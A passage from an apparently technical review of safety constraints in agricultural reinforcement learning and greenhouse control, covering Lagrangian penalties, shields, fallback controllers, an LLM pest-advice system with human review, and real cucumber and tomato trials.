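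For nitrogen, the measured variable is even further from the harm. The harm occurs when nitrate washes into the water below the field, which *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* lists among the things farmers can't find out. The limit therefore usually applies to the total amount applied, say 80 kg per hectare per season. A farm can meet that limit with small doses on a growing crop or with one large dose the day before a storm, which may wash much of it away.

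### Capping a season's total

One way to train a policy under a seasonal cap is to charge it for the capped input. The Davis survey by Liu and colleagues describes the standard version, Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the constrained problem into a single score to maximise:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − ω)

As before, J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected total use, and ω is the cap. The multiplier λ is a price on each unit of use. With an ordinary fixed penalty, the developer has to guess this price. Here, training adjusts it after every few simulated seasons:

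λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − ω))

The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment. The price rises while average use is above the cap and falls while it is below, but never becomes negative.

In the earlier example, the yield curve was 24N − 0.08N², nitrogen was priced at 3.5 kg of grain, and the best dose was 128 kg per hectare. If we add a cap of 80 kg and set α to 0.1, the first dose is 48 kg over the cap, so λ rises from zero to 4.8. At that extra price, the best dose is 98 kg. The next two adjustments lower it to 87 and then 83 kg, and it settles at 80 kg when λ reaches 7.7. This final price is useful to the grower because it means that one more kilogram of nitrogen would earn 7.7 kg of grain after subtracting the price of the nitrogen.

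The method enforces a cumulative constraint, so it controls only the average. If the yearly limit is 80 kg, a policy that applies 60 kg in half of all seasons and 100 kg in the rest meets it on average, and λ stops rising even though half the seasons exceed the limit. A regulator who set that limit for each year would not accept this.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, applied the method to a simulated winter lettuce crop in the Netherlands. They combined all departures from the target bands for temperature, humidity and CO2 into one weighted violation cost and capped it at 0.7. They also gave the controller the time of day and a newer type of neural network. These are the results for three of the controllers they tested:

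| Controller | Profit, € per m² | Violation cost (cap 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.78 | 0.858 |
| Adjusted price | 3.54 | 0.695 |
| Adjusted price, time of day and new network | 3.89 | 0.698 |

The paper reports that the full controller cut violations by 18.65% and raised profit by 2.91%. The middle row shows that adjusting the penalty produced the whole drop in violations but lowered profit by 6%. The other two changes more than made up for the lost profit, but the fixed-penalty controller lacked them. The profit gain is also smaller than the spread between runs. The comparison includes only one fixed penalty, and a higher one might have reduced violations just as much.

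The full controller's violation cost was 0.698 ± 0.029. If 0.029 is a standard deviation and the runs are spread symmetrically around their average, nearly half exceeded the cap.

A single budget for every kind of violation also treats some violations as equal that few growers would regard as equally bad. In this study, each half hour adds 0.003 to the total if the air is 1 °C too cold, and 0.0007 if humidity is one percentage point too high. If every violation counts in full, a budget of 0.7 would allow either humidity of 81% for 500 of the crop's 960 hours or a single spell of nearly 12 hours at 0 °C, which is 10 °C below the limit.

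The formula also discounts later violations by 2% per half-hour step. Taken literally, this means a violation counts 38% as much if it happens a day later, and less than 0.01% as much if it happens ten days later. The budget would then hardly limit violations after the first few days.

The test conditions were easier than those in a real greenhouse. The controller received perfect weather forecasts for the next six hours. The researchers varied the model's parameters by up to 2.5%, but they drew new values every half hour, so the errors largely averaged out. In a real greenhouse, an error such as underestimated heat loss would persist all winter.

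### Counting what the farm applies

For anything the farm applies itself, a simpler method keeps every season within the cap, as long as the records and equipment are accurate. The software keeps a running total and blocks any order that would exceed the cap, which turns the cumulative constraint into a limit on each action. If the crop has already received 65 kg of an 80 kg allowance, the largest permitted dose is 15 kg. This doesn't work for leaching, because the controller doesn't directly set the amount leached and usually can't measure it.

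Solow and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in WOFOSTGym against three standard reinforcement learning methods. The limits were 80 kg of fertiliser per hectare and 40 cm of water for the season. The learned policies received a reward for yield and a large penalty for exceeding either limit. The rule applied nitrogen and water until it reached the limits, then stopped.

The rule never breached the limits, but its average reward was lower than that of the trained policies, probably because it used up its allowance without regard to what the crop needed at the time. The penalty for one breach was larger than a whole season's reward for yield, so the trained policies can't have breached the limits often if their average was higher, but they may have done so occasionally.

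Solow and colleagues conclude that the simple approach is not good enough for real crops. This is a fair criticism of its timing, but a developer could combine it with a learned policy. The policy would decide when to fertilise, and a running total would block any dose that took the total above the limit. This would keep most of the policy's extra yield and make a breach impossible in the simulator. It would work best if the policy trained with the block in place, because it could then learn to save some of the allowance for later.

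### Correcting an action before it reaches the pump

Some instantaneous constraints involve several actions at once. Suppose an agronomist wants to avoid washing fertiliser out of the soil and sets the limit w + 0.5n ≤ 30, where w is the day's irrigation in millimetres and n is the day's nitrogen in kilograms per hectare. If the policy proposes 20 mm of water and 40 kg/ha of nitrogen, the left-hand side is 20 + 20 = 40, which exceeds the limit by 10.

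Projection replaces the proposal with the nearest allowed action. On a graph of w against n, the shortest way back to the limit is at right angles to its boundary, in the direction (1, 0.5). Moving one unit in that direction lowers the left-hand side by 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so the correction needs 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8 units. The allowed action is

(20 − 8 × 1, 40 − 8 × 0.5) = (12, 36)

and 12 + 18 is exactly 30. A proposal that is already within the limit stays as it is.

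The nearest action depends on the units. If the same program measures water in centimetres, the proposal becomes (2, 40) and the limit becomes 10w + 0.5n ≤ 30. The nearest allowed action is about 1 cm of water and 39.95 kg of nitrogen, so nearly all of the cut is in water. Both answers obey the limit, but they are different treatments for the crop. An agronomist might prefer a third, such as keeping the 20 mm of water and postponing half of the nitrogen. The developer therefore has to decide how to weigh a change in water against a change in nitrogen, and this decision can be overlooked when the rule is simply to choose the "nearest" action.

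Liu and colleagues suggest building the projection into the last layer of the neural network, so that the policy trains with the actions the equipment will carry out. If a developer adds the projection only after training, the policy may keep producing plans that depend on actions it can't take.

The greenhouse studies use a simple form of projection for their equipment. In the lettuce greenhouse of Msaad and colleagues, the heating can supply between 0 and 150 watts per square metre. The learned policy can raise or lower the previous setting by at most 15 watts per half hour, and the software then limits the result to the 0 to 150 range. The heating setting therefore stays within both limits whatever the neural network produces. This guarantee requires no crop model or training data, but it covers only the heating setting, not the air temperature.

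### Shields and fallback controllers

An action that is allowed now can make a later breach of the limits unavoidable. Suppose the air must stay above 15 °C, the greenhouse cools by 4 °C an hour without heating, and the pipes take half an hour to warm up. If the controller waits until the air reaches 15 °C to turn on the heating, the temperature will fall to 13 °C before the heat arrives.

A shield is software that predicts the consequences of each proposed action and replaces the action if it would leave no way to stay within the limits. In this example, the shield has to turn the heating on at 17 °C, whatever the policy proposes. A related method, the control barrier function, limits how quickly the temperature may approach the limit. If each step may close at most a quarter of the remaining gap to a 15 °C limit, air at 19 °C may cool by 1 °C in the next step, but air at 17 °C by only 0.5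 °C. In an almond orchard, researchers tested a learned irrigation controller that included a check on unsafe actions.

Both methods depend on an accurate prediction. If the greenhouse loses 6 °C an hour on a windy night instead of the predicted 4 °C, a shield that acts at 17 °C would let the air fall to 14 °C. Liu, Fan and colleagues chose the Lagrangian method partly because shields and barrier functions usually need a very precise model.

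That objection is weaker for air temperature than for crop growth. Developers can estimate a greenhouse's heat loss from a few days of readings, and a shield that acts at 18 °C would also work on the windy night. A shield meant to prevent a poor harvest two months later would need a far better crop model than anyone has.

A fallback controller is a simple, well-understood controller that takes over when the main one fails or a shield rejects its proposed action as unsafe. The hand-written rules from the March day in the tomato greenhouse could serve as one. They may be less profitable than an optimised policy, but a grower can read them and predict what they will do.

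The developer also has to decide when to switch to the fallback controller. Sensible triggers include a missing or frozen sensor reading, a plan that doesn't arrive in time, and a policy whose actions the shield keeps rejecting. The switch has to happen while the fallback controller can still bring conditions back within safe limits. If the air is already at 5 °C and the boiler is cold, even good heating rules may not warm the air in time to save the crop.

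A fallback controller also needs its own sensors, at least for the most dangerous faults. If both controllers read the same thermometer and it is stuck at 20 °C, both will leave the heating off. Software also cannot replace a broken fan, so some countries legally require backup equipment in animal houses.

### Planning ahead with a margin

Model predictive control builds this kind of look-ahead into the main controller. At every step, the controller uses a model and a weather forecast to search for the best sequence of actions over the next few hours. It applies only the first action, measures the result and plans again. For example, with a four-hour horizon and half-hour steps, a controller for a lettuce greenhouse plans eight settings each for heating, vents and CO2, applies the first of each, and makes a new plan half an hour later.

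Predictive control is good at respecting limits on the equipment, but limits on the climate are harder to enforce. If the humidity is already 81% and no permitted action can bring it below 80% in half an hour, an optimiser that treats 80% as a strict limit will find no acceptable plan. Msaad et al. and van Laatum et al. therefore turn their climate limits into penalties. In the lettuce study, the penalty for humidity that is five points too high for an hour is 0.7 cents per square metre, so the controller will leave the humidity too high whenever drying the air would cost more than that.

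Because no model is exact, a controller can aim for a stricter limit than the real one. When Msaad and colleagues tested their controllers with uncertain parameters, they had predictive control plan for at most 78% humidity to protect the limit of 80%. If the controller held the humidity at 78% throughout and the errors had a standard deviation of one point, the air would exceed 80% in about 44 of the crop's 1,920 half-hour steps. With a standard deviation of two points, that would rise to about 305 steps. A wider margin would make this rarer, but drying the air often means venting heat and CO2 that the grower has paid for.

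Robust predictive control bases the safety margin on prediction errors. *Efficient Greenhouse Temperature Control with Data-Driven Robust Model Predictive Control* (2019) applies it to greenhouse heating, where a wrong weather forecast can let the temperature go past its limits and damage the crop. The controller looks for a plan that keeps the temperature within those limits for every forecast error in a chosen set. A larger set makes the plan safer but more cautious, and an error outside the set can still cause a breach.

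### Predictive control against reinforcement learning

Msaad and colleagues compared predictive control with a reinforcement learning policy trained on 100 simulated lettuce crops. They scored each controller by its profit and its total reward, which is profit minus the penalties for going outside the climate limits. With an exact model and known weather, the learned policy did much worse on both measures. Predictive control could run the greenhouse up to a limit without crossing it, while the learned policy handled the limits poorly.

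They then drew 30 sets of model parameters, each within 5% of the original values, and kept each set for a whole crop. This is a harder test than redrawing the parameters every half hour, because the errors persist. The learned policy now earned more profit than predictive control with a short horizon, but its total reward was still lower. Since the total is profit minus penalties, the extra profit must have come with larger violations. A grower who looked only at profit would have chosen the controller that protected the crop less. The researchers acknowledge that their learned policy did worse than they expected, so the result is weak evidence of what a better one could do.

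Predictive control has a different weakness with tomatoes, whose fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop. A controller that plans one hour ahead counts the full cost of heating but almost none of the fruit that the heating will produce. Planning for the whole crop with a detailed greenhouse model takes too much computation.

Van Laatum and colleagues combined a learned policy with predictive control. Every five minutes, the learned policy simulates what it would do over the next hour. Predictive control then searches for a better plan that leaves the greenhouse and crop in nearly the same state as the simulation does, so it can't save money now by neglecting the plants. The program scores both plans and applies the first action of the better one. This comparison is useful because the search sometimes returns a worse plan than the learned policy's. It isn't a safety fallback, because the score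 combines profit with penalties and both plans may break a limit.

The researchers tested the combination on 25 weather records that the policy had not trained on. It scored 54% higher than the learned policy alone and 80% higher than predictive control with the same one-hour horizon. They attribute the improvement over the learned policy to fewer violations and lower operating costs. *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control* (2024) instead uses reinforcement learning to tune the predictive controller's parameters. Van Laatum and colleagues report that this approach also did better than either method alone.

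The tomato result is encouraging but comes from favourable conditions. Each simulation lasted one day. The controller was given the weather and the full state of the crop, and it planned with the same model that simulated the greenhouse, so its predictions contained no model error. A real greenhouse would test how well the combination works when predictions are wrong, which is the main worry about predictive control.

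The scores also don't show how often a crop was outside its limits. Msaad and colleagues report profit and total reward but no violation rates. The winter lettuce study combines the size and duration of violations into one number, so a low value could mean many small violations or a few dangerous ones. A grower would need to know how many hours the climate was outside each band, the longest continuous spell and the worst value reached. Researchers could easily report these, because their simulators already calculate the climate at every step.

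### Checking written advice in Ghana

Limits can also apply to advice that a language model writes. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts pest-control advice for small farms in Ghana. The language model might recommend a banned pesticide or the wrong dose. Text cannot be projected onto the nearest safe version, so the system checks each draft against a database and rewrites it if it fails.

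When a farmer reports a problem such as armyworm in maize, the program first searches a store of answers that agricultural extension officers have approved. It can reuse an answer only if the crop, pest and growth stage all match. It then calculates a similarity score from the location and the description of the damage, and sends the stored answer if the score is at least 0.83.

If no stored answer is close enough, the program turns the report into a database query about registered pesticides. A language model drafts advice from the results. A second step checks that the product is currently registered and suits the crop's growth stage, and that the dose is permitted. A local officer then reviews the draft and can change it before the farmer receives it.

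Li and colleagues tested five versions on 1,240 simulated reports. To pass, an answer had to satisfy every rule.

| Version | Share of answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% |
| With passages from reference documents | 71% |
| With database queries | 83% |
| With database queries and automatic checking | 89% |
| Full system, with the memory of approved answers | 94% |

The database queries produced the largest single improvement. A search for similar passages can find a document about the right pest but miss that a product is not allowed at the crop's current growth stage. A database can store that rule explicitly. Even so, 6% of the full system's answers failed, or about 74 of 1,240. The rules in the database are exact, but a language model checks the draft against them and can make mistakes. Ordinary code would be more predictable for checking doses and product names.

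Another language model judged which answers passed. Li and colleagues compared its judgments with the officers' decisions on 135 drafts from training workshops. The judge caught 16 of the 19 drafts that the officers had substantively changed, and wrongly flagged two good ones. These counts imply 96% agreement, although the paper reports 91.9%. In either case, 19 faulty drafts are too few to measure the judge's error rate precisely.

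The officers' changes show why human review is still useful. In 16 of the 19 drafts they changed, the officers corrected or added details about the choice or dose of pesticide, such as a local brand name or an exact dilution. In nine, they improved the safety instructions, for example about protective clothing or keeping the spray away from water.

Stored answers may be a gap in this protection. In the simulation, 59.6% of reports received a stored answer, which skipped both drafting and checking. The paper states that officers validate all drafts, but also that the system serves stored answers immediately, so it is unclear whether an officer sees them again. If the authorities banned a pesticide after an officer had approved an answer recommending it, the system could keep recommending that pesticide until someone updated the memory. Checking every stored answer against the current register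 just before sending it would close this gap and should add little delay.

### Unmeasured harms and conflicting limits

A controller can break a limit even when it can measure the conditions the limit depends on. Solow and colleagues trained policies to grow potatoes in WOFOSTGym with a penalty of 10,000 for nutrient runoff, which occurs when rain or irrigation falls while fertiliser is still on the soil surface. They tried four versions, in which the policy could observe the day's rainfall, the amount of fertiliser on the surface, both or neither.

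The version with both readings kept to the limit better, but it still had some runoff over 15 test seasons. One likely reason is that the policy can't determine from today's rainfall whether it will rain tomorrow on the fertiliser it spreads today. A shield that blocked fertiliser whenever rain was forecast would prevent some of this runoff, but unexpected rain would still cause some.

Harms that nobody measures are harder to prevent. A running total of irrigation doesn't detect clogged drippers, and a humidity limit doesn't prevent a disease that spreads in dry air. People can also set a limit at the wrong value, and the software will still enforce it.

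Limits can also conflict. On a cold, damp night, opening the vents lowers both humidity and temperature. More heating would help with both, but in the lettuce greenhouse of Msaad and colleagues, heating can rise by only a tenth of its maximum every half hour, so it takes five hours to go from zero to full power. If the cold arrives sooner than forecast, the controller may be unable to meet the temperature, humidity and heating limits at the same time.

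When limits are enforced through penalties, the weights determine which limit the controller breaks if it cannot meet them all. In that study, being 1 °C too cold for half an hour carries the same penalty as about seven points of excess humidity. The winter lettuce study by Liu, Fan and colleagues uses the same temperature and humidity bands, but there 1 °C too cold is equivalent to only about four points. On the same night, the first controller would therefore let the air get much damper than the second would to avoid the same drop in temperature. Liu, Fan and colleagues describe their weights as a way to put degrees, percentages and parts per million on a comparable scale, which is not an agronomic reason to risk mould rather than cold. An agronomist could set the priority directly, for example by having the controller protect the minimum temperature first and use any spare heating capacity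 to dry the air.

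## What happened when such controllers ran real crops?

Msaad, Liu, van Laatum and their colleagues tested their greenhouse controllers in simulators. A trial with living plants takes up a heated greenhouse for months and exposes the software to pests, faulty equipment and staff mistakes, which most simulators leave out. Several of the best-documented trials took place in Wageningen's research greenhouses at Bleiswijk in the Netherlands. The software did better than the growers in some trials and worse in others.

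### Growers, a digital twin and a learned controller

On 11 January 2023, staff in Bleiswijk planted the same cucumber variety in three identical compartments of 96 m², each with a different decision-maker. Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues describe the trial in *AGROS*, the project's final report. All three decision-makers aimed for the highest net profit, calculated as the value of the harvest minus the cost of heat, electricity and CO2. The last harvest was on 11 May.

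A member of the greenhouse staff ran the first compartment with advice from a crop physiologist, a cultivation expert and an irrigation expert. A digital twin ran the second. It combined Wageningen models of the greenhouse climate and the cucumber crop, and re-evaluated its strategy every day by simulating alternatives. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the climate in the third. Its training took more than two million simulations, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Profitable cultivation possible with AI*.

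| | Reference growers | Digital twin | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, lamps, screens, CO2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irrigation and fruit pruning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaf picking, fogging, choice of heating system | Yes | No | No |
| Information about the plants | People's observations | Measurements by hand | None |
| Light use efficiency, g/mol | 24.5 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| Net profit | Highest | Lowest | Middle |

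The learned controller had the smallest role. For the first three weeks, its compartment ran on the same settings the growers used, and the controller took over only after the first fruits had set. It then received data on the weather and the greenhouse climate, but not on the crop. Pruning followed a pre-set plan, and Dieleman and colleagues think this limited the compartment's harvest.

Light use efficiency is the weight of cucumbers harvested per mole of light, where a mole is a fixed number of photons. The growers harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre. They spent the most on energy and CO2 but also earned the most, because their plants used light so efficiently. The twin's crop had the lowest energy and CO2 costs and the lowest earnings.

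HortiDaily's *Learning to grow AI is like raising a child*, a summary of a newspaper interview, reports that the learned controller produced roughly 10% fewer cucumbers than the growers. That agrees with the efficiency figures, because the compartments received similar amounts of light, but the article's total of 24 cucumbers per square metre is far too low to match them. The controller also raised the temperature by about 2 °C for an hour in the middle of the night, which Guido Jansen, a researcher on the project, called a strange choice for growers. Nobody could look up the reason because the policy is a neural network, but the crop coped well with the larger temperature swings.

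### When should the lamps be on?

Electricity for the lamps was by far the largest cost, and the three compartments used the lamps differently. In *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, the slides and notes of a talk about the trial, Dieleman, Elings and colleagues show how one assumed number led to this difference. The lamps produced 2.5 micromoles of light per joule, so a mole of light took 0.11 kWh, which cost 3.3 cents off-peak and 4.4 cents during peak hours.

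The twin's developers assumed, from an earlier cucumber crop, that each mole of light would yield at most 21 grams of fruit. At €1.73 per kilogram, that is worth 3.6 cents, which covers the off-peak electricity price but not the peak price. The twin therefore dimmed the lamps during peak hours, but only to 50%, because the researchers wanted to keep conditions stable. The growers assumed 25 grams, worth 4.3 cents, which almost covers the peak price, so they left the lamps on. The learned controller had trained on a simulated crop that also used light efficiently, and it too kept the lamps on for many hours.

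Both assumptions were close to the result. The growers assumed 25 grams and got 24.5, while the twin's assumption was 21 grams and its plants produced 20.1, so the researchers left its lighting strategy unchanged. But the twin's plants might have been able to produce more than 21 grams. The twin also controlled the temperature and pruning, and if its settings lowered the efficiency, an assumption that was too cautious would still have looked correct.

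Temperature is one possible reason the growers' crop performed better. The growers kept each day's average temperature close to a line that rises with the amount of light. Under both automatic controllers, the average temperature over the whole crop was similar, but the temperature varied much more from day to day. For the twin this was by design, as it heated less on expensive days and made up for it a day or two later. Dieleman and colleagues suggest that the variation may have lowered the efficiency in both compartments. They also mention differences in fruit load as a possible cause, and say it is hard to tell what made the difference.

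The ranking by profit also depends on the prices. The researchers fixed them at the end of 2022, when energy was exceptionally expensive, and then set a high price for cucumbers because no greenhouse could have made a profit otherwise. The growers spent heavily on a vigorous crop to earn the money back at harvest. With cheaper cucumbers and the same energy prices, the twin's lower spending would have reduced its profit less, and could even have increased it.

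### One compartment per method

The trial had only one compartment for each controller, so the growers' 9,000 or so cucumbers count as a single result. Two compartments under the same controller would also differ a little, for instance because one has a colder outer wall or a clogged dripper. Measuring that variation takes at least two compartments under the same controller.

Suppose that identically managed compartments differ in light use efficiency with a standard deviation of 5%. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of about 7%. A gap as large as the 9% between the growers and the learned controller would appear by chance in about one pair in five. A gap as large as the 18% between the growers and the twin would appear in only about one pair in a hundred. If the standard deviation between compartments were 10%, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 9%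 half the time and one as large as 18% a fifth of the time. If all three methods were equally good, the growers would still come first in one trial out of three.

Running all three compartments the same way for one crop would have given an estimate of this variation. Swapping the controllers between compartments over several crops would have been better, because each method would have run in both the best and the worst compartment. Dieleman and colleagues don't claim more than the design allows, and they describe the trial as a learning experience rather than a competition.

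The comparison also combines several differences. Only the growers could choose which leaves to pick and when to use the fogging system. If the learned controller's crop did worse because of its fixed pruning plan, a better climate policy would not have helped much.

Even leaving chance aside, the result is weak evidence that human-designed knowledge did harm, because the learned controller also relied on such knowledge. It got all its experience from greenhouse and crop models that people had written, although it looks like the controller with the least built-in knowledge and the twin looks like the one with the most. Without being told, it arrived at a rule similar to the growers' rule that temperature should follow light, because following it raises production in the crop model. It also inherited three weeks of the growers' decisions and a pruning plan.

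So both automatic controllers depended on simulation. The growers, who ranked first, had both expert knowledge and a direct view of the plants, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The twin may also have lost money because its planning horizon was short. It weighed costs against the cucumbers expected in the next two weeks, about the time each fruit took to grow. The benefit in April of spending on a stronger plant in January would hardly have counted.

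In all three compartments, people harvested, controlled pests, measured the plants and entered the drainage readings into the control loop by hand. The researchers chose hand measurements so that a failed sensor could not disrupt the crop decisions. This protected the cucumbers, but the trial therefore shows little about how the twin would perform with a broken crop sensor. Jansen says a grower is still needed when something unexpected happens.

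Dieleman and colleagues consider the twin the closest to commercial use, even though it earned the least. It can account for changing energy and product prices, and its reasoning steps are explicit, so they can change one and see what happens. They want the learned controller to have feedback from the crop, and explanations of its decisions, before it is used commercially.

### The second cucumber trial

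The follow-up project, AGROS II, grew cucumbers in three compartments from January to May 2026. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026) describes the plan for a digital twin, a self-learning algorithm and a group of cultivation experts to run one compartment each, again with the goal of the highest net profit.

The experts worked differently from those in 2023. Every two weeks, they judged the crop's condition from a dashboard of climate, substrate and plant data and decided what to change. They could enter the greenhouse only after that, to check whether they had been right and revise their decisions, according to Kas als Energiebron's *Workshops DigitaliseringsEvent 8 september 2026*, the programme of a Dutch growers' event. Because their compartment was partly a test of the dashboard, it isn't the same benchmark as the growers' compartment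 in 2023.

Wageningen University & Research reports on its project page that the twin controlled the climate and water supply effectively and that production in the experts' compartment was in line with the plan. The page has no figures for yield or profit and no result for the learning algorithm, so readers cannot tell from it whether either automatic controller did better than in 2023.

Results described as "in line with the plan" could differ considerably from it. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* stated in 2023 that the growers' harvest had very closely matched the plan and that this showed how robust the plan was. According to the final report, the plan was for 94 cucumbers per square metre and the growers harvested 27% more, mainly because they kept more fruit on the plants in the last five or six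 weeks.

In 2027, the project will run another trial in which the twin helps growers manage climate and water each day, while the growers stay in control. The trial could show whether the twin's advice is useful, but it will provide less evidence about what happens when nobody checks the twin's decisions, because growers can reject a bad one before it reaches the crop.

### Earlier rounds of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

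The *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* gives each team a real greenhouse compartment. Teams grew cucumbers in the first edition (2018), cherry tomatoes in the second (2020) and lettuce in the third (2022). Maree, Zhang and colleagues, who organised the fourth, write in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025) that algorithms outperformed experienced growers in earlier editions, citing the papers on the cucumber and cherry tomato editions.

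An algorithm is more likely to beat growers by luck in a contest with several teams than in a trial of a single controller. Suppose five teams and one group of growers are equally good, and luck decides the order. The growers would come first one time in six, and at least one team would beat them the other five times. A claim that algorithms can beat growers therefore needs either a large margin or repeated wins by the same team.

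Kenneth Tran captained the winning team in both the first and third editions of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads 'Team Koala' to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. The crops were different, so a single lucky greenhouse compartment can't explain both wins. But the wins don't show how much of the success was due to the software rather than to Tran and his teams.

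The winning teams had a lot of horticultural knowledge. Greenhouse Grower's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge: And the Winner Is …* reports that AuTomatoes won the cherry tomato edition. Its members came from Delft University of Technology, the greenhouse builder Van der Hoeven, the crop research company KeyGene and Hoogendoorn, which makes greenhouse climate computers. The lettuce winner, Koala, combined Tran's company Koidra with researchers from Cornell and Rutgers. HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the team focused on crop temperature, used no LED lamps and saved on heat and CO2.

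In the simulated round of the lettuce edition, where the Davis team came second, the search for the best settings had also turned the lamps almost off. The simulated result therefore matched the direction of the real one, but only for this one setting.

### Dwarf tomatoes without access to the software

The fourth edition, in autumn 2024, was the strictest test of autonomy. Five international teams and a sixth team of Maree and colleagues each had a 96 m² compartment, assigned at random. They grew a dwarf cherry tomato in pots, which needs little handling. The organisers called the sixth team, their own, the Reference, but it also used an algorithm, so this edition did not compare algorithms with human growers.

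Each team had only one crop, which went into the greenhouse on 3 September. The teams could adjust their software until 15 September, after which they had no access to it. They could follow the crop on a public dashboard but could never visit it. The software set the climate, lamps, irrigation, pot spacing and harvest date. Greenhouse staff moved and harvested the pots when it sent the instruction.

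The score was profit per square metre per day. A pot's value depended on the weight and quality of its ripe fruit, and a pot with less than a third of its fruit red was worth nothing.

| Team | Average pots per m² | Days | Ripe fruit, g per pot | Cost, € per pot | Profit, cents per m² per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 39.7 | 70 | 219 | 0.44 | 34 |
| MuGrow | 33.1 | 70 | 252 | 0.74 | 18 |
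| Trigger | 33.4 | 80 | 268 | 0.73 | 13 |
| Reference | 25.3 | 74 | 275 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Agrifusion | 25.0 | 78 | 258 | 0.72 | 12 |
| Tomatonuts | 23.0 | 80 | 283 | 0.91 | 4 |

All six crops made a profit, though the calculation leaves out harvest labour, transport and other business costs. IDEAS earned almost twice as much as the next team, mainly because it kept its pots close together until late in the crop. Growers normally space plants out as soon as the leaves start to overlap. Waiting was a good choice under the scoring rules because a pot's value stopped rising with weight at 150 grams of ripe fruit. Every team was well above that, so the extra fruit on widely spaced plants was worth nothing.

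By a rough calculation, closer spacing explains nearly all of the difference in profit between IDEAS and the Reference, leaving little for better climate control to explain. Both spent about €17 per square metre. If the Reference had kept as many pots per square metre as IDEAS at the same total cost, and sold each pot for the same price, its profit would have risen from 13 to about 33 cents a day, almost exactly what IDEAS earned.

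Dense planting also caused problems that the score did not measure. On 20 October, the plants were so intertwined that staff had trouble moving them. Plants in several compartments had yellow lower leaves and thin stems. People buy these potted plants partly for their looks, but the organisers had no clear way to measure appearance and used fruit weight instead. A real grower using the winning strategy might have lost sales.

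The best crop's yield was equivalent to 45 kg of tomatoes per square metre a year, compared with about 30 kg for cherry tomatoes in ordinary lit greenhouses. The 45 kg figure is the yield of one 70-day autumn crop multiplied by 5.2, which assumes that every crop in the year would do as well and that no days are lost between crops. Maree and colleagues attribute the high yield mainly to the plant density that the pot system allows, so it is better evidence about the growing system than about the controllers.

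### Late harvests and a stopped water supply

Every team harvested too late. Maree and colleagues used fruit samples they had taken during the season to estimate the profit from earlier harvests, and found that the best date was 5 to 11 days before the actual one. An earlier harvest would have raised IDEAS's profit by 17% and MuGrow's by 50%.

One reason is that the software's camera hung above the plants, and leaves hid the lower tomatoes, particularly in dense crops. The scoring rules also made caution sensible, because waiting a few days too long cost a little, whereas harvesting before a third of the fruit was red would have lost everything. The teams may have accepted a lower profit to avoid that risk.

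The most serious failure was in Trigger's compartment, where irrigation stopped completely. The team's software decided when to water based on the weight of pots on a scale, and the correct reading depended on how many pots were there at each spacing. The team had given staff instructions for arranging the pots, but the arrangement still produced misleading readings. An extra pot, for example, adds weight just as wet soil does. The organisers allowed people to intervene when a whole crop was at risk, and they approved a manual correction.

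Two teams also overruled their software near the end. Trigger brought its harvest forward because colour differences in the camera images had distorted its ripeness estimate. Tomatonuts brought its harvest forward by about ten days because it feared whitefly damage, although Wageningen's pest experts did not consider the infestation risky. The team's algorithm had no data on pests, so it could not have responded to them.

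In the competition, teams lost 10 cents per pot for each intervention. The table uses figures from Maree and colleagues, who leave out these penalties. A single penalty would cut Trigger's profit from 13 to about 9 cents a day and drop it from third place to fifth.

For safety, the human interventions matter more than the ranking. One of the six controllers stopped watering its crop, and the plants survived because people noticed and acted. Six crops are too few to estimate a useful failure rate, since one failure in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. Simulation tends to miss this kind of fault, because it arose from the interaction between the software, a sensor and the staff who moved the pots.

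All six programs in the trial ran for more than two months without crashing, and they coped with late data and lost sensor connections. Some teams used a simple fallback that worked: they sent setpoints for several days ahead, so the greenhouse had instructions to follow if the connection failed. But staff inspected the compartments regularly and repaired equipment when they or someone watching the data noticed a problem. Maree and colleagues say that software would have to take over these checks before a greenhouse could be fully autonomous.

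The teams didn't have to disclose their code, so nobody can say exactly how much human knowledge each system contained. All the teams had some to draw on, because the rules required each to include agricultural experts, and the organisers supplied data from an earlier crop, a greenhouse simulator and a dwarf tomato model. HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that Tomatonuts afterwards acknowledged a significant difference between simulation and the real greenhouse. Trigger found that it had known too little about the greenhouse's technical systems.

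Wageningen University & Research has scheduled a fifth edition for 2026. A compartment run by growers would make its results easier to interpret, and a second compartment for each team would help even more.

### A vendor's tomato trial in Ohio

Koidra has also tested its software, KoPilot, against an expert grower at Ohio State University. According to HortiDaily's *AI outperforms conventional cherry tomato growing by 9.6%*, which relies on the company's account, the trial ran from the end of June to mid-November in two compartments of 482 m² with the same planting density and maintenance. KoPilot controlled the climate in one and the grower managed the other. Over 13 weeks of harvest, KoPilot's compartment yielded 9.6% more cherry tomatoes.

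KoPilot uses physics-informed machine learning, which combines known physical relationships with patterns learned from data. The result is weak evidence for the value of built-in knowledge, because the trial didn't include a version of the software without it. The results are more credible than an ordinary advertisement because the United States Department of Agriculture funded the work and GreenSys 2025, a greenhouse conference, selected them for a plenary session.

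The compartments were five times the size of those in Bleiswijk, but each method still had only one. In the AGROS trial, the growers' light use efficiency was about 10% higher than the learned controller's, while in Ohio the software's yield was about 10% higher than the grower's. Each gap could reflect a real difference between the methods, but ordinary differences between compartments could also account for much of it.

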